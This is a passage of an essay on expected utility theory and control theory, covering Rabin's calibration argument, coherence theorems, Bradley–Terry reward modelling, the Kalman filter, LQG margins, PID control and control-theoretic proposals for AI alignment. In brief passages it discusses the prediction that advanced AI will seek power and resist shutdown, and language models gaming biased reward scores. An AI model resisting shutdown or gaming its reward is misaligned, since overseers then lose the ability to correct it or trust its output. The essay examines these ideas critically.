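Suppose a woman would turn down a coin flip that would either lose her $10 or win her $11, however rich she was. Call the value of the last $10 she owns one unit. Because she refuses the flip, the next $11 are worth at most one unit to her. She would also refuse if she were $11 richer, so the $11 after that are worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the following $11 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … never exceeds 11, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 11 units to her. By the same reasoning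 applied to losses, the last $100 she owns are worth more than 12 units to her. She must therefore also refuse a coin flip that would either lose her $100 or win her a billion.

Many sensible people refuse the first bet, but none would refuse the second. The argument holds even if we assume caution only below a certain level of wealth. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

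Rabin's argument assumes that utility depends on total wealth, which is a convention rather than one of the four axioms. An economist could keep all four axioms and treat outcomes as gains and losses instead. That would avoid the absurd result, but the economist could then choose a new starting point for every decision, so the theory would rule out much less. Rabin thinks expected utility theory is useful for many purposes, such as understanding why people insure against large losses. For modest bets, he prefers to explain people's choices by loss aversion, the tendency in prospect theory to feel losses more than gains.

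### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Counterexamples show that a theory sometimes fails but not how often, because researchers choose cases where they expect it to fail. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one of that person's choices, picked at random.

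They then trained a series of neural networks, each restricted to the form of a particular theory. The expected utility version could learn any utility function but had to average it using the stated probabilities. The prospect theory version could also learn how people distort the probabilities. An unrestricted network could combine all the information about both gambles in any way. A fourth model used one of two utility functions and one of two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles. The researchers measured how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

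| Model | Correct about the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

Expected utility theory does surprisingly well in this test. Switching to prospect theory removes less than one error per hundred problems, and switching to the unrestricted network removes 3.4. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither classic theory allows. But the expected utility model learned its utility function from about 9,000 problems, so the test shows how well the theory can fit after extensive training, and an economist who had to specify the function in advance would do worse.

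No simple successor has emerged. According to a commentary quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, which helped fund the study, dozens of competing theories have appeared since prospect theory, with little agreement on which is best. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 90,000 decisions in two-player games and found that a neural network again predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

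### What coherence arguments prove

The usual reply to this evidence is that the theory describes how people ought to choose. Savage applied this reply to himself. When Allais put the problem to him, he chose as most people do, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake.

Another defence is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed 2,400 is arguably worse than just getting nothing, and if these are different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. But a theorist who may relabel outcomes after seeing each choice can make any behaviour consistent with the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main challenges to the theory even as an account of rational choice: infinite values, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and the kind of caution Allais described.

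The most popular argument that people should obey the axioms is the money pump. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but prefers A to C. They start with A, trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a dollar to trade C for A. They now have what they started with, minus a dollar, and a trader could repeat the process.

AI safety researchers have used such arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. They reason that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and that a sufficiently advanced agent won't do this, so it will maximise expected utility. People often add that the agent will seek power and resist being switched off. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and argues that no theorem supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's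 theorem and Savage's theorem do not mention losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that inconsistent probabilities lead to bets that are certain to lose, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

The essay mainly disputes completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. It probably wouldn't, which means they have a gap in their preferences. This gap could expose them to a money pump, in which they trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that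 their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming.

Some readers replied that the essay defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that results linking some kind of waste to some kind of inconsistency should count, but this dispute is mostly about words. The essay seems right that an agent can avoid waste without complete preferences, at least if it remembers what it has refused.

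Rohin Shah had already raised a separate objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to the history the robot brings about and 0 to every other. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still show a pressure towards having goals, even if they don't prove that an agent will have them.

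One way to avoid Shah's triviality is to restrict what the utilities can be about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers values that depend only on the state of a small, fully predictable world at a final time. An agent in that setting could fail to be a maximiser. If it ends at X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point ends at Y when it could have reached X, no utility function that ranks X and Y differently fits both choices. The theory therefore makes a definite claim about an agent only after someone specifies what the agent is supposed to care about, which the axioms don't do.

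This debate is evidence that the theory has influenced research, because people have spent more than fifteen years using its terms to argue about machines that mostly didn't exist yet. It is weaker evidence that the influence helped, because if the essay is right, the theory's reputation led researchers to cite a theorem that nobody had proved.

### Drilling, health and portfolios

Decision analysts use the theory much as von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote it. They list a client's options, estimate the chances of each outcome, measure the client's utilities with indifference questions, and recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

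Suppose an oil company can drill a well that will earn it $10 million if there is oil and lose it $2 million if there isn't. The chance of oil is 25%, so drilling would earn $1 million on average. But the owners say they would be indifferent between keeping their money and a gamble with a 30% chance of the gain and a 70% chance of the loss. If the gain has a utility of 1 and the loss a utility of 0, not drilling has a utility of 0.3 and drilling has an expected utility of 0.25. An analyst would therefore advise against drilling.

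The advice is only as reliable as the answer of 30%. Kahneman and Tversky warned that subtle changes in how an analyst asks the questions can greatly change the values people express (*Prospect Theory. An Analysis of Decision Making Under Risk*, a version of their paper issued through a decision-analysis firm). If a different wording had produced 20%, the analyst would have told the owners to drill.

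Health economists use a question of the same form, called the standard gamble. They ask a patient to imagine choosing between living with, say, severe arthritis and a treatment that would either restore full health or cause immediate death. If the patient is indifferent when the chance of success is 85%, a year with arthritis counts as 0.85 of a healthy year, and ten such years count as 8.5 "quality-adjusted" years. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses quality-adjusted years to judge whether treatments are worth their cost, so such valuations affect which treatments patients receive. The link to the theory is looser in practice, because in many surveys researchers instead ask how many years of life a person would give up for full health, which involves no gamble. The standard gamble is also subject to the effect that Allais exploited. People who give certainty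 extra weight will favor living with arthritis, the certain option, and their answers will make the condition look milder than it is.

In finance the theory gives an exact formula for how much to invest in a risky asset. If an investor's utility has a convenient form, maximising average utility is equivalent to maximising a portfolio's average return minus a penalty for its variance, which measures how much the return fluctuates. With one risky asset and a safe one, the best share to put in the risky asset is *μ*/(*γσ*²), where *μ* is its average return above the safe rate, *σ*² is its variance and *γ* measures the investor's caution. If *μ* is 6%, *σ* is 20% and *γ* is 3, the best share is 0.06/(3 × 0.04), or half.

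Nobody knows *μ*. An estimate based on twenty years of returns would have a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a reasonable range for *μ* runs from about −3% to 15%. Across that range, the best share goes from betting against the asset to borrowing money to buy more of it. The formula is very sensitive to the number that investors know least about. The problem gets worse with many assets, because a portfolio of 25 requires estimates of 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances.

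The alternative is to divide the money equally, which requires no estimates. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), compared equal shares with 14 optimising models on seven sets of real returns. No model was consistently better than equal shares, because estimation errors outweighed the gains from optimising. With figures typical of the US stock market, *Optimal versus naive diversification* estimates that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Later researchers have often beaten equal shares by using better statistical models of how assets move together, which improved the estimates without changing the theory of choice.

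### One number for each answer

Language model developers measure utilities on a much larger scale than any decision analyst does. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these judgments to fit a score to each answer, and train the model to produce high-scoring answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this approach central to aligning language models with human preferences. The scores come from the theory of choice, although training a model to earn reward over time draws on Markov decision processes.

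The standard way to fit them is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers adjust the scoring network to make the probability it assigns to people's choices as high as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to differences between scores. Peterson and colleagues used the same kind of formula to turn the expected utilities of two gambles into the probability that someone picks one of them.

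Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok by asking about risk. The main difference in Bradley–Terry is that the unit comes from how often people disagree or change their minds. If 73% prefer X to Y and 73% prefer Y to Z, both gaps are 1 and the model predicts that 88% will prefer X to Z. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is still arbitrary, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

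Inferring strength of preference from frequency can be badly misleading. Suppose 95% of people prefer an answer that spells a name correctly, and 95% prefer an answer that gives a safe dose of a drug instead of a dangerous one. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same gap, about 2.9, although the safe dose matters far more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection and adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so developers can't observe the frequencies. In its experiments, Bradley–Terry scores were poor predictors of how much better people said one answer was than another.

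Combining many people's judgments can also violate transitivity, even when each person's judgments satisfy it. Suppose three annotators rank answers X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, best first. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The best the model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for each pair.

Comparing answers in pairs also doesn't always reveal which annotators disagree with each other. If half the annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, every comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers need rankings of three or more answers to tell such groups apart.

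*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other practical limits. The basic model cannot represent ties, it combines safety and helpfulness into one number, and it tends to reward long answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a likely reason for such biases. If the better answers in the data are often more detailed or polite, the scoring network may reward those qualities even where they don't help. A language model trained on those scores can then get high scores without giving better answers.

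Despite these problems, this is probably the theory's most important use in building systems. Developers use the idea that one number can summarise a preference, even though they know the assumptions behind it are false. They combine it with length penalties, separate scores for different qualities and tests on new comparisons.

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to their answers. A single utility function fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones'. This method successfully measures how consistent a model's answers are, but a model that answers consistently might not pursue the outcomes it chose when it acts.

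### Economists on elegance

Economics has valued elegant theories of choice for longer than any other field, and some economists think this has done harm. Duhs (1994), in *Elegance in Economics*, says that elegance helps determine whether economists accept a piece of work, and complains that they seldom ask what makes a model elegant. He thinks graduate schools teach respect for mathematical technique much more than awareness of the philosophy behind it. The Nobel laureate Paul Krugman wrote after the 2008 financial crisis that his profession had mistaken beauty for truth.

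Rabin argues that economists took expected utility theory "literally—but not seriously", and gives the example of experiments that pay people in lottery tickets instead of cash. Experimenters often do this because, in the theory, a 10% chance of a prize is worth exactly twice as much as a 5% chance, whatever the utility function. This is meant to cancel out people's caution about money. But the theory also implies that people are hardly cautious about the ten or twenty dollars at stake in a laboratory, so if it is true, there is nothing to cancel. If people are in fact cautious about such sums, the theory is false and the method has no justification.

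He also mentions that economists had no equally tractable alternative, which is a better reason for the theory's survival. Peterson and colleagues found that on datasets as small as those earlier psychologists had, theories invented by people usually predicted choices better than neural networks did. The networks did better only when trained on thousands of problems. For most of expected utility theory's history, then, its simplicity was also a practical advantage, because nobody had enough data to fit anything much more complicated.

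## Cybernetics and control theory

Expected utility theory identifies the best option but leaves open how an agent carries it out despite outside disturbances. Control theory addresses that problem, for example in keeping a ship on course through waves or a room at 20°C through a cold night. A controller uses feedback to repeatedly correct the remaining error.

Suppose a thermostat checks a room once an hour and finds it 4°C too cold. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 2°C and then to 1°C. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, the room is 6°C too warm an hour later, then 9°C too cold, then 13.5°C too warm. The gain is the size of the correction relative to the error, and a loop is unstable when its errors grow like this. High gain makes a controller respond quickly but can also make it unstable.

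Engineers built feedback devices long before they had a theory of them. From 1788, James Watt's steam engines had governors, in which a pair of spinning balls swung outwards as the engine sped up and partly closed the steam valve. James Clerk Maxwell published his mathematical analysis of governors in 1868.

### Wiener's predictor

In 1940 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, began working on how to hit bombers from the ground. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, so gunners had to aim at where the aircraft would be by then. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian Peter Galison, describes how Wiener treated the pilot and the aircraft as a single machine and tried to predict its future movements from its recent ones.

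Wiener's first design followed smooth curves well but overshot enormously whenever the aircraft turned. He concluded that there was a trade-off between accuracy and stability, and to find the best compromise he needed a quantity to minimise. Wiener (1942) explained to his sponsors in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* that the real goal was to maximise hits, but that calculus is poorly suited to whole numbers. He therefore minimised the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He admitted that this had "serious faults". A shell that bursts 100 yards from an aircraft is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away, but the squared error of the second miss is about 310 times as large.

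The predictor's input was a record of the aircraft's positions at one-second intervals. Wiener calculated how strongly its movements at one moment correlated with its movements one second later, two seconds later and so on. From these correlations he worked out the best weights for a sum of past positions:

predicted position in 20 seconds = *w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀,

where *x*ₖ is the position *k* seconds ago.

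The method works only if the statistics are stationary, meaning the correlations stay the same over time. A pilot who changes tactics when the shooting starts breaks this assumption. Even with stationary statistics, predicting 20 seconds ahead is hard. Suppose an aircraft drifts around its average course, and the correlation between its drift now and its drift a second later is 0.8. The best prediction of the drift one second ahead is 0.8 times the present drift. If the correlation keeps shrinking by the same factor each second, it is only about 0.01 after 20 seconds, and the record is almost useless for predicting the drift that far ahead.

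Warren Weaver, the mathematician who supervised the project, wrote in 1941 that Wiener's work was probably close to the best anyone could do in designing a predictor. He also doubted that it would lead to a design that factories could mass-produce. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of wartime control engineering, reports that one visitor who tried a prototype in July 1942 felt it was reading his mind. Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

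Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had proposed the rival method. Its simplest version extends a straight line through the aircraft's position ten seconds ago and its present position. The predicted position in 20 seconds is three times the present position minus twice the old one. An aircraft that has flown from the 4,000-yard mark to the 5,000-yard mark in those ten seconds should reach 3 × 5,000 − 2 × 4,000 = 7,000 yards.

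Wiener compared the methods on flights 303 and 304, which the Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board had recorded. He counted a prediction as a hit if it came within 40 yards.

| Calculation | Flight | Hits, statistical method | Hits, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | 303 | 43 | 41 |
| December 1942 | 304 | 48 | 53 |
| January 1943 | 303 | 23 | 22 |
| January 1943 | 304 | 49 | 55 |

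In December Wiener had calculated the weights from flight 303 alone, so only flight 304 was a fair test. On that flight the straight-line method scored more hits, although Wiener's statistical method, which he had designed to minimize squared error, seemed to have a slightly lower squared error. In January he used data from both flights and added his statistical correction to Bode's method, but the plain straight line still scored more hits overall.

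Two flights are very little evidence, and Wiener thought a proper study would need dozens or hundreds. He still advised the military to concentrate on making predictors easier to produce and to use in the field. His contract ended in January 1943. According to a 2005 review of a Wiener biography in The New York Review of Books, the Army chose a less sophisticated Bell system because it needed something sooner. That was probably part of the reason, but the Army also had little reason to wait, given Wiener's own figures.

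The Bell system, called the M-9, went into service with radar and with shells that exploded when they came near a target. Mindell reports that in the summer of 1944, guns using this system shot down about 10% of the V-1 flying bombs sent against England in the first month, and 34% in the next six weeks, after the Army moved the guns to the coast. The M-9's calculations relied on the assumption that the target flew at a constant altitude. This assumption was poor for human pilots but suited the V-1, which had no pilot and flew straight and level.

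Wiener's mathematics had much more influence than his machine. History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem* quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, crediting the 1942 report on the method with "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem". Mindell traces much post-war work on estimation and control to the same report.

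### The Kalman filter

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer, published a method that also minimises squared error but is far easier to use. Wiener's solution needed a long record with unchanging statistics. Kalman's method uses a model of how the system moves, so it can handle changing statistics, and a computer has to store only the current estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

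That measure is the variance, the average squared error. Suppose a navigator estimates that a spacecraft is 10 km from a marker, with a variance of 4, and an instrument with a variance of 1 gives a distance of 12 km. The filter then takes three steps:

- The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.
- The new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 km.
- The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The new estimate is closer to the measurement because the measurement is the more reliable source, and the combined estimate is more reliable than either source alone. If the spacecraft's unpredictable motion adds 1 to the variance before each new measurement, the variance first rises to 1.8, and the next gain is 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. With further measurements, the gain and the variance after each update both settle at about 0.62. When the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this method updates on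 evidence in the same way as the walker with the umbrella.

For a system that obeys linear equations, the Kalman filter has the smallest average squared error of any linear method, and of any method at all if the errors are normally distributed. The result is elegant, although squared error is chosen partly for convenience.

Stanley Schmidt's group at NASA's Ames Research Center adopted the Kalman filter almost at once for navigating to the Moon. The equations of spaceflight aren't linear, so the group used straight-line approximations around the latest estimate. The filter was then no longer provably optimal, but it worked well. On Apollo flights, astronauts used a sextant to measure angles between stars and landmarks on the Earth or Moon, and a computer with about 2,000 words of erasable memory updated the estimate after each sighting. For most of the journey, this onboard estimate was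 a backup to radio tracking from the ground. Rounding errors on such a small computer could make a calculated variance negative, which is impossible, so James Potter at MIT rewrote the filter to store square roots instead. Engineers now use versions of the filter in aircraft, satellite-navigation receivers and many other devices.

### An optimal controller with no margin

Engineers soon combined the Kalman filter with an equally tidy theory of control. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort for a system that obeys linear equations. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, gives the solution, in which each control input is a weighted sum of the system's current state variables. If the controller has only noisy measurements, it can use the filter's estimate in place of the true state, and the combination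 is still optimal. This method is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, and its model assumes that the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed).

Its elegance helped make it popular. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, lists "Nice formulas" among the reasons, along with an automatic design method and reasonable computing requirements. The slides also mention its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where engineers often have good models.

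No model is exact, so engineers also want a gain margin, which is how far the real effect of a controller's push can differ from the expected effect before the loop becomes unstable. Under standard conditions, LQR stays stable if the real push is at least half as strong as expected, with no upper limit. It was unclear whether LQG had any guarantee of this kind until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

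Tu (2017) works through the counterexample, which is surprisingly small. Apart from random disturbances, it is an object that moves according to

acceleration = 2 × velocity − position + push.

Without any push, the object's motion is unstable. The designer chooses *q*, the penalty on squared velocity relative to squared push, and *σ* is the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. A controller that could measure the velocity would push with −*f* × velocity, where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). A controller with only noisy position measurements needs a Kalman filter, whose gain is *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). The loop with the filter becomes unstable if the real push exceeds the expected push by more than the fraction 1/(*fd*).

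With *q* and *σ* both equal to 60, *f* and *d* are both 10. The controller that measures the velocity would remain stable with a motor at slightly more than a fifth of its expected strength, or at a thousand times that strength. The controller with the filter becomes unstable if the motor is just over 1% too strong. If *q* and *σ* are about 10,000, the tolerance shrinks to 0.01%. Therefore, no margin, however small, holds for all LQG controllers.

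A much cruder rule can stabilise the same object. If the push is −4 × position − 4 × velocity, the loop is stable whenever the motor has more than half its expected strength. In practice the controller would have to estimate velocity from noisy position measurements, which would make it jittery and limit the gain, but a designer could accept some jitter to get a reasonable stability margin.

Doyle's result is consistent with the optimality theorem, because LQG minimises the penalty for the system as modelled, and that penalty doesn't account for errors in the model. Like the portfolio formula in expected utility theory, LQG gives a unique answer that can be extremely sensitive to its inputs. Doyle and Gunter Stein showed in 1979 that designers can often recover a good margin by pretending that extra noise enters along with the controller's push. In the 1980s researchers developed robust control,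 which accounts for errors in the model from the start.

### What industry uses

Most industrial controllers use a much simpler formula. If *e* is the error, a PID controller's output is

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*.

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, which roughly means that the controller responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how the error is changing.

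The proportional term alone leaves a permanent error. Suppose it is 0°C outside and each unit of heating keeps a room 1°C warmer than the outside air. If a controller adds 4 units for each degree below 20°C, the room will settle at 16°C, because an error of 4°C produces the 16 units needed to stay there. Raising the gain to 9 only brings the room to 18°C. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so the room can settle only when the error is zero. The derivative term reduces the heating when the error is shrinking quickly, which limits overshooting.

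PID control came from practice. Bennett (1993) notes in *Development of the PID controller* that simple mechanical regulators were widespread by the end of the nineteenth century. Nicolas Minorsky published an analysis of the three-term (PID) controller in 1922, after observing how helmsmen steered ships. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says PID control succeeded because it works reasonably well in most applications, usually needs no model of the process, and is fairly easy to adjust.

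In 2017, Tariq Samad, a longtime Honeywell engineer, reported the best-known survey of industrial impact. He asked members of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control to rate a list of methods.

| Method | High impact | Low or no impact |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 100% | 0% |
| Model predictive control | 78% | 9% |
| System identification (fitting models to data) | 61% | 9% |
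| Nonlinear control | 22% | 35% |
| Adaptive control | 17% | 43% |
| Robust control | 13% | 43% |

Only 23 people answered, and they gave opinions rather than counts of machines. In a later survey that Samad and colleagues reported in 2020, 91% of respondents rated PID as having high impact, compared with 64% for estimation and filtering (which includes the Kalman filter), 62% for model predictive control and 26% for robust control.

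Lane Desborough and Randy Miller of Honeywell found in 2002 that 97% of more than 11,000 basic controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills used PID. Control Global's *Keys to successful process control technologies* gives a figure of over 99% for feedback systems in general, but this is a trade blog's estimate. Desborough and Miller also found that plant staff had switched 36% of PID controllers to manual and that only about a third performed acceptably or better, so PID's popularity does not prove that its users get good results.

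Model predictive control is the most successful of the more sophisticated methods. The controller uses a model to plan its actions over the next few minutes or hours, carries out only the first step, then measures the result and plans again. Unlike LQG, it can account for limits such as a maximum pressure. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries developed it in the 1970s, and theorists proved general stability results later. Qin and Badgwell surveyed the companies that sell it and counted more than 4,500 applications by the end of the 1990s.

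Model predictive control usually works on top of PID. Shah, Nohr and Patwardhan (2019) describe a monitoring programme at the oil company Saudi Aramco that covers about 15,000 PID loops and 50 applications of model predictive control. One such application can set the targets for dozens of loops, so comparing the counts understates the importance of model predictive control. The IEEE Control Systems Society quotes 3–5% more throughput and 10–20% less variation in quality from advanced process control, but those figures come from a vendor.

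Robust control's low rating is a little surprising, since researchers developed it to fix the fault that Doyle found. One likely reason is that a cautiously tuned PID loop already has a decent margin. Another is that plant staff can adjust its three numbers without understanding a theory of uncertainty.

### Purpose and variety

Wiener wanted to do much more than build better machines. In 1943 he, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued that behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a goal. Wiener named the broader field cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman, in a 1948 book about control and communication in animals and machines.

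As Najafi and Galison recount, the philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition excluded almost nothing. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve could count as purposeful, as could a brick that falls on a passer-by. Wiener and Rosenblueth accepted that even a weighted roulette wheel was purposeful, but distinguished it from devices that actively correct themselves. Shah's example of a twitching robot raises a similar difficulty, since the robot maximises a utility function only because someone wrote the function to fit its behaviour.

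Mindell shows that treating people as parts of feedback loops was already a common idea among engineers. Harold Hazen, for example, proposed in 1941 that researchers study the human gunner as a control device. Wiener rarely cited such predecessors, which made cybernetics look more like a new science and less like a generalisation of existing practice.

The clearest theorem of early cybernetics is the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented in 1956. Suppose a machine is knocked out of line by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 8, and its operator can turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The operator can limit the machine to three final positions by bringing errors of 0, 1 and 2 degrees to 0, errors of 3, 4 and 5 to 3, and errors of 6, 7 and 8 to 6, but no strategy leaves fewer than three. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses lead to at least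 *D*/*R* outcomes, provided that two disturbances met by the same response always have different outcomes.

The proof of Ashby's law is only a counting argument. It assumes that, under any given response, each outcome can result from at most one disturbance. Many real cases don't meet this condition. For example, thick walls keep out small changes in the weather without any response from the heating. The law is a useful warning that a controller with too few options will fail, but a designer can't use it to work out which options to add.

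Later theorists proved sharper limits. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd showed in 2000 that feedback can reduce uncertainty about a system's state further than control without measurement can, but the extra reduction is at most the amount of information the controller has about that state. According to another theorem, a controller needs more than one bit of information per second to stabilise a linear system whose error would otherwise double every second. Engineers can apply that limit when they control machines over slow or crowded networks, although it draws more on Shannon's information theory than on Ashby's work.

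### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People still cite the title as proof that brains or AI systems must contain models of the world, but the theorem itself is much weaker.

Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Take a heating system that knows the weather and chooses a setting. The proof runs roughly as follows:

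1. Suppose that in cold weather the system sometimes picks a setting that produces 19°C and sometimes one that produces 21°C.
2. Always producing whichever of the two temperatures is already more common overall would make the temperature more predictable.
3. So in any given weather, all the settings that an optimal system uses must produce the same temperature.
4. If it uses several such settings, it can drop all but one without losing anything. The simplest optimal system therefore has one setting for each kind of weather.

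The "model" in the title is this assignment of settings to weather, which needn't resemble what people normally mean by a model. If one setting produces the same temperature in all weather, a heater stuck on that setting counts as a model of the weather. A regulator that always keeps the room at 5°C counts as perfectly good, because the result is fully predictable. Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator can see the system's state, so it never has to infer or remember anything, though a model would be most useful for those tasks.

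The writer johnswentworth proposed a repair in 2021, in which the regulator first stores a memory of its observations and later learns which of many possible goals it must pursue. If the goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that permits the best performance must record how probable each state of the system is, given the observations. Such a memory is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense, but the result depends on the variety of goals, so a thermostat, which has only one, can do without such a model. More recent theorems use causal models to reach similar conclusions about capable agents.

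In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle for linear systems. It covers far fewer cases than Conant and Ashby's title, but it is more practical because engineers can use it to work out what to build. If a controller removes an error completely despite a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, it must contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. For a steady heat leak, this part is the integral term of a PID controller. For a vibration, it is an oscillator at the same frequency, which designers of disk drives use to cancel the regular wobble of a spinning disk.

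### Cybersyn and the decline of cybernetics

One of the most ambitious applications of cybernetics was Project Cybersyn, which the British consultant Stafford Beer began designing in 1971 for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile. Beer wanted factories to send production figures to a computer in Santiago each day by telex, a network for typed messages. Software would check the figures for unusual changes and alert the factory first, then higher levels of management if the problem persisted. The software's statistical method was closely related to the Kalman filter. The team also built an operations room with screens and armchairs, but the government never used it for routine decisions.

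When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and to direct the trucks that were still running. Most of the benefit came from the communications network, which would have been useful without any theory of regulation. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could test whether the full system worked.

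By then cybernetics was losing ground in the United States. The New York Review of Books says Shannon's theory of communication won because it was "mathematically elegant, clear, and easy to apply", while Wiener wrote about continuous signals just as digital computers were taking over. This is a point in favour of elegance, although the reviewer was judging with almost sixty years of hindsight. Personal and political events also contributed to the decline. Wiener refused military funding after the war, and in the early 1950s he broke with Warren McCulloch and the young researchers working with him on the brain.

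Cybernetics also covered too much to last as a single field. Researchers who wanted to study brains, computers or societies could join neuroscience, computer science or sociology, which had their own methods. Hallgren (2025) judges in *A Natural History of Agency* that feedback models succeeded in engineering but were inadequate for systems that learn or must model other agents. Control engineers had narrower problems and could see whether their solutions worked. Aircraft makers, refineries and space agencies kept paying for those solutions whether or not the same equations explained the mind.

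### Control theory and AI alignment

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that AI alignment research relies too much on observations of particular models and should seek the kind of formal guarantees that control theory provides. Perrier proposes that researchers divide the control of AI into ten layers, from physical hardware to government policy, and specify how a change in one layer affects the others.

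In Perrier's toy example, training changes a model's parameters by a controlled amount plus random noise, and a safety score is a known weighted sum of the parameters plus more noise. LQR and LQG apply directly under these assumptions. But nobody knows a weighted sum of a large language model's parameters that reliably measures its safety, and the relationship is not linear. Doyle's result is also a serious problem, because an optimal controller may tolerate almost no error in its model of the system. Perrier lists robust control among the available tools, but its guarantees require someone to specify how wrong that model could be.

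The systems people have built are much simpler. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human preferences and penalised them for drifting too far from the original model. A proportional controller adjusted the penalty during training, raising it by 1% at the next step if the drift was 10% above its target. In 2020 Adam Stooke and colleagues used all three PID terms to adjust penalties in simulated robots that had to learn a task within a safety limit, which reduced overshooting. In 2025 Nguyen and colleagues tried a PID method for steering the internal activity of language models.

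These are working uses of feedback in AI, mostly in experiments. They don't provide the guarantees Perrier wants. There is no documented case of a developer using a control-theoretic proof to show that a deployed language model is safe.

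## Markov decision processes

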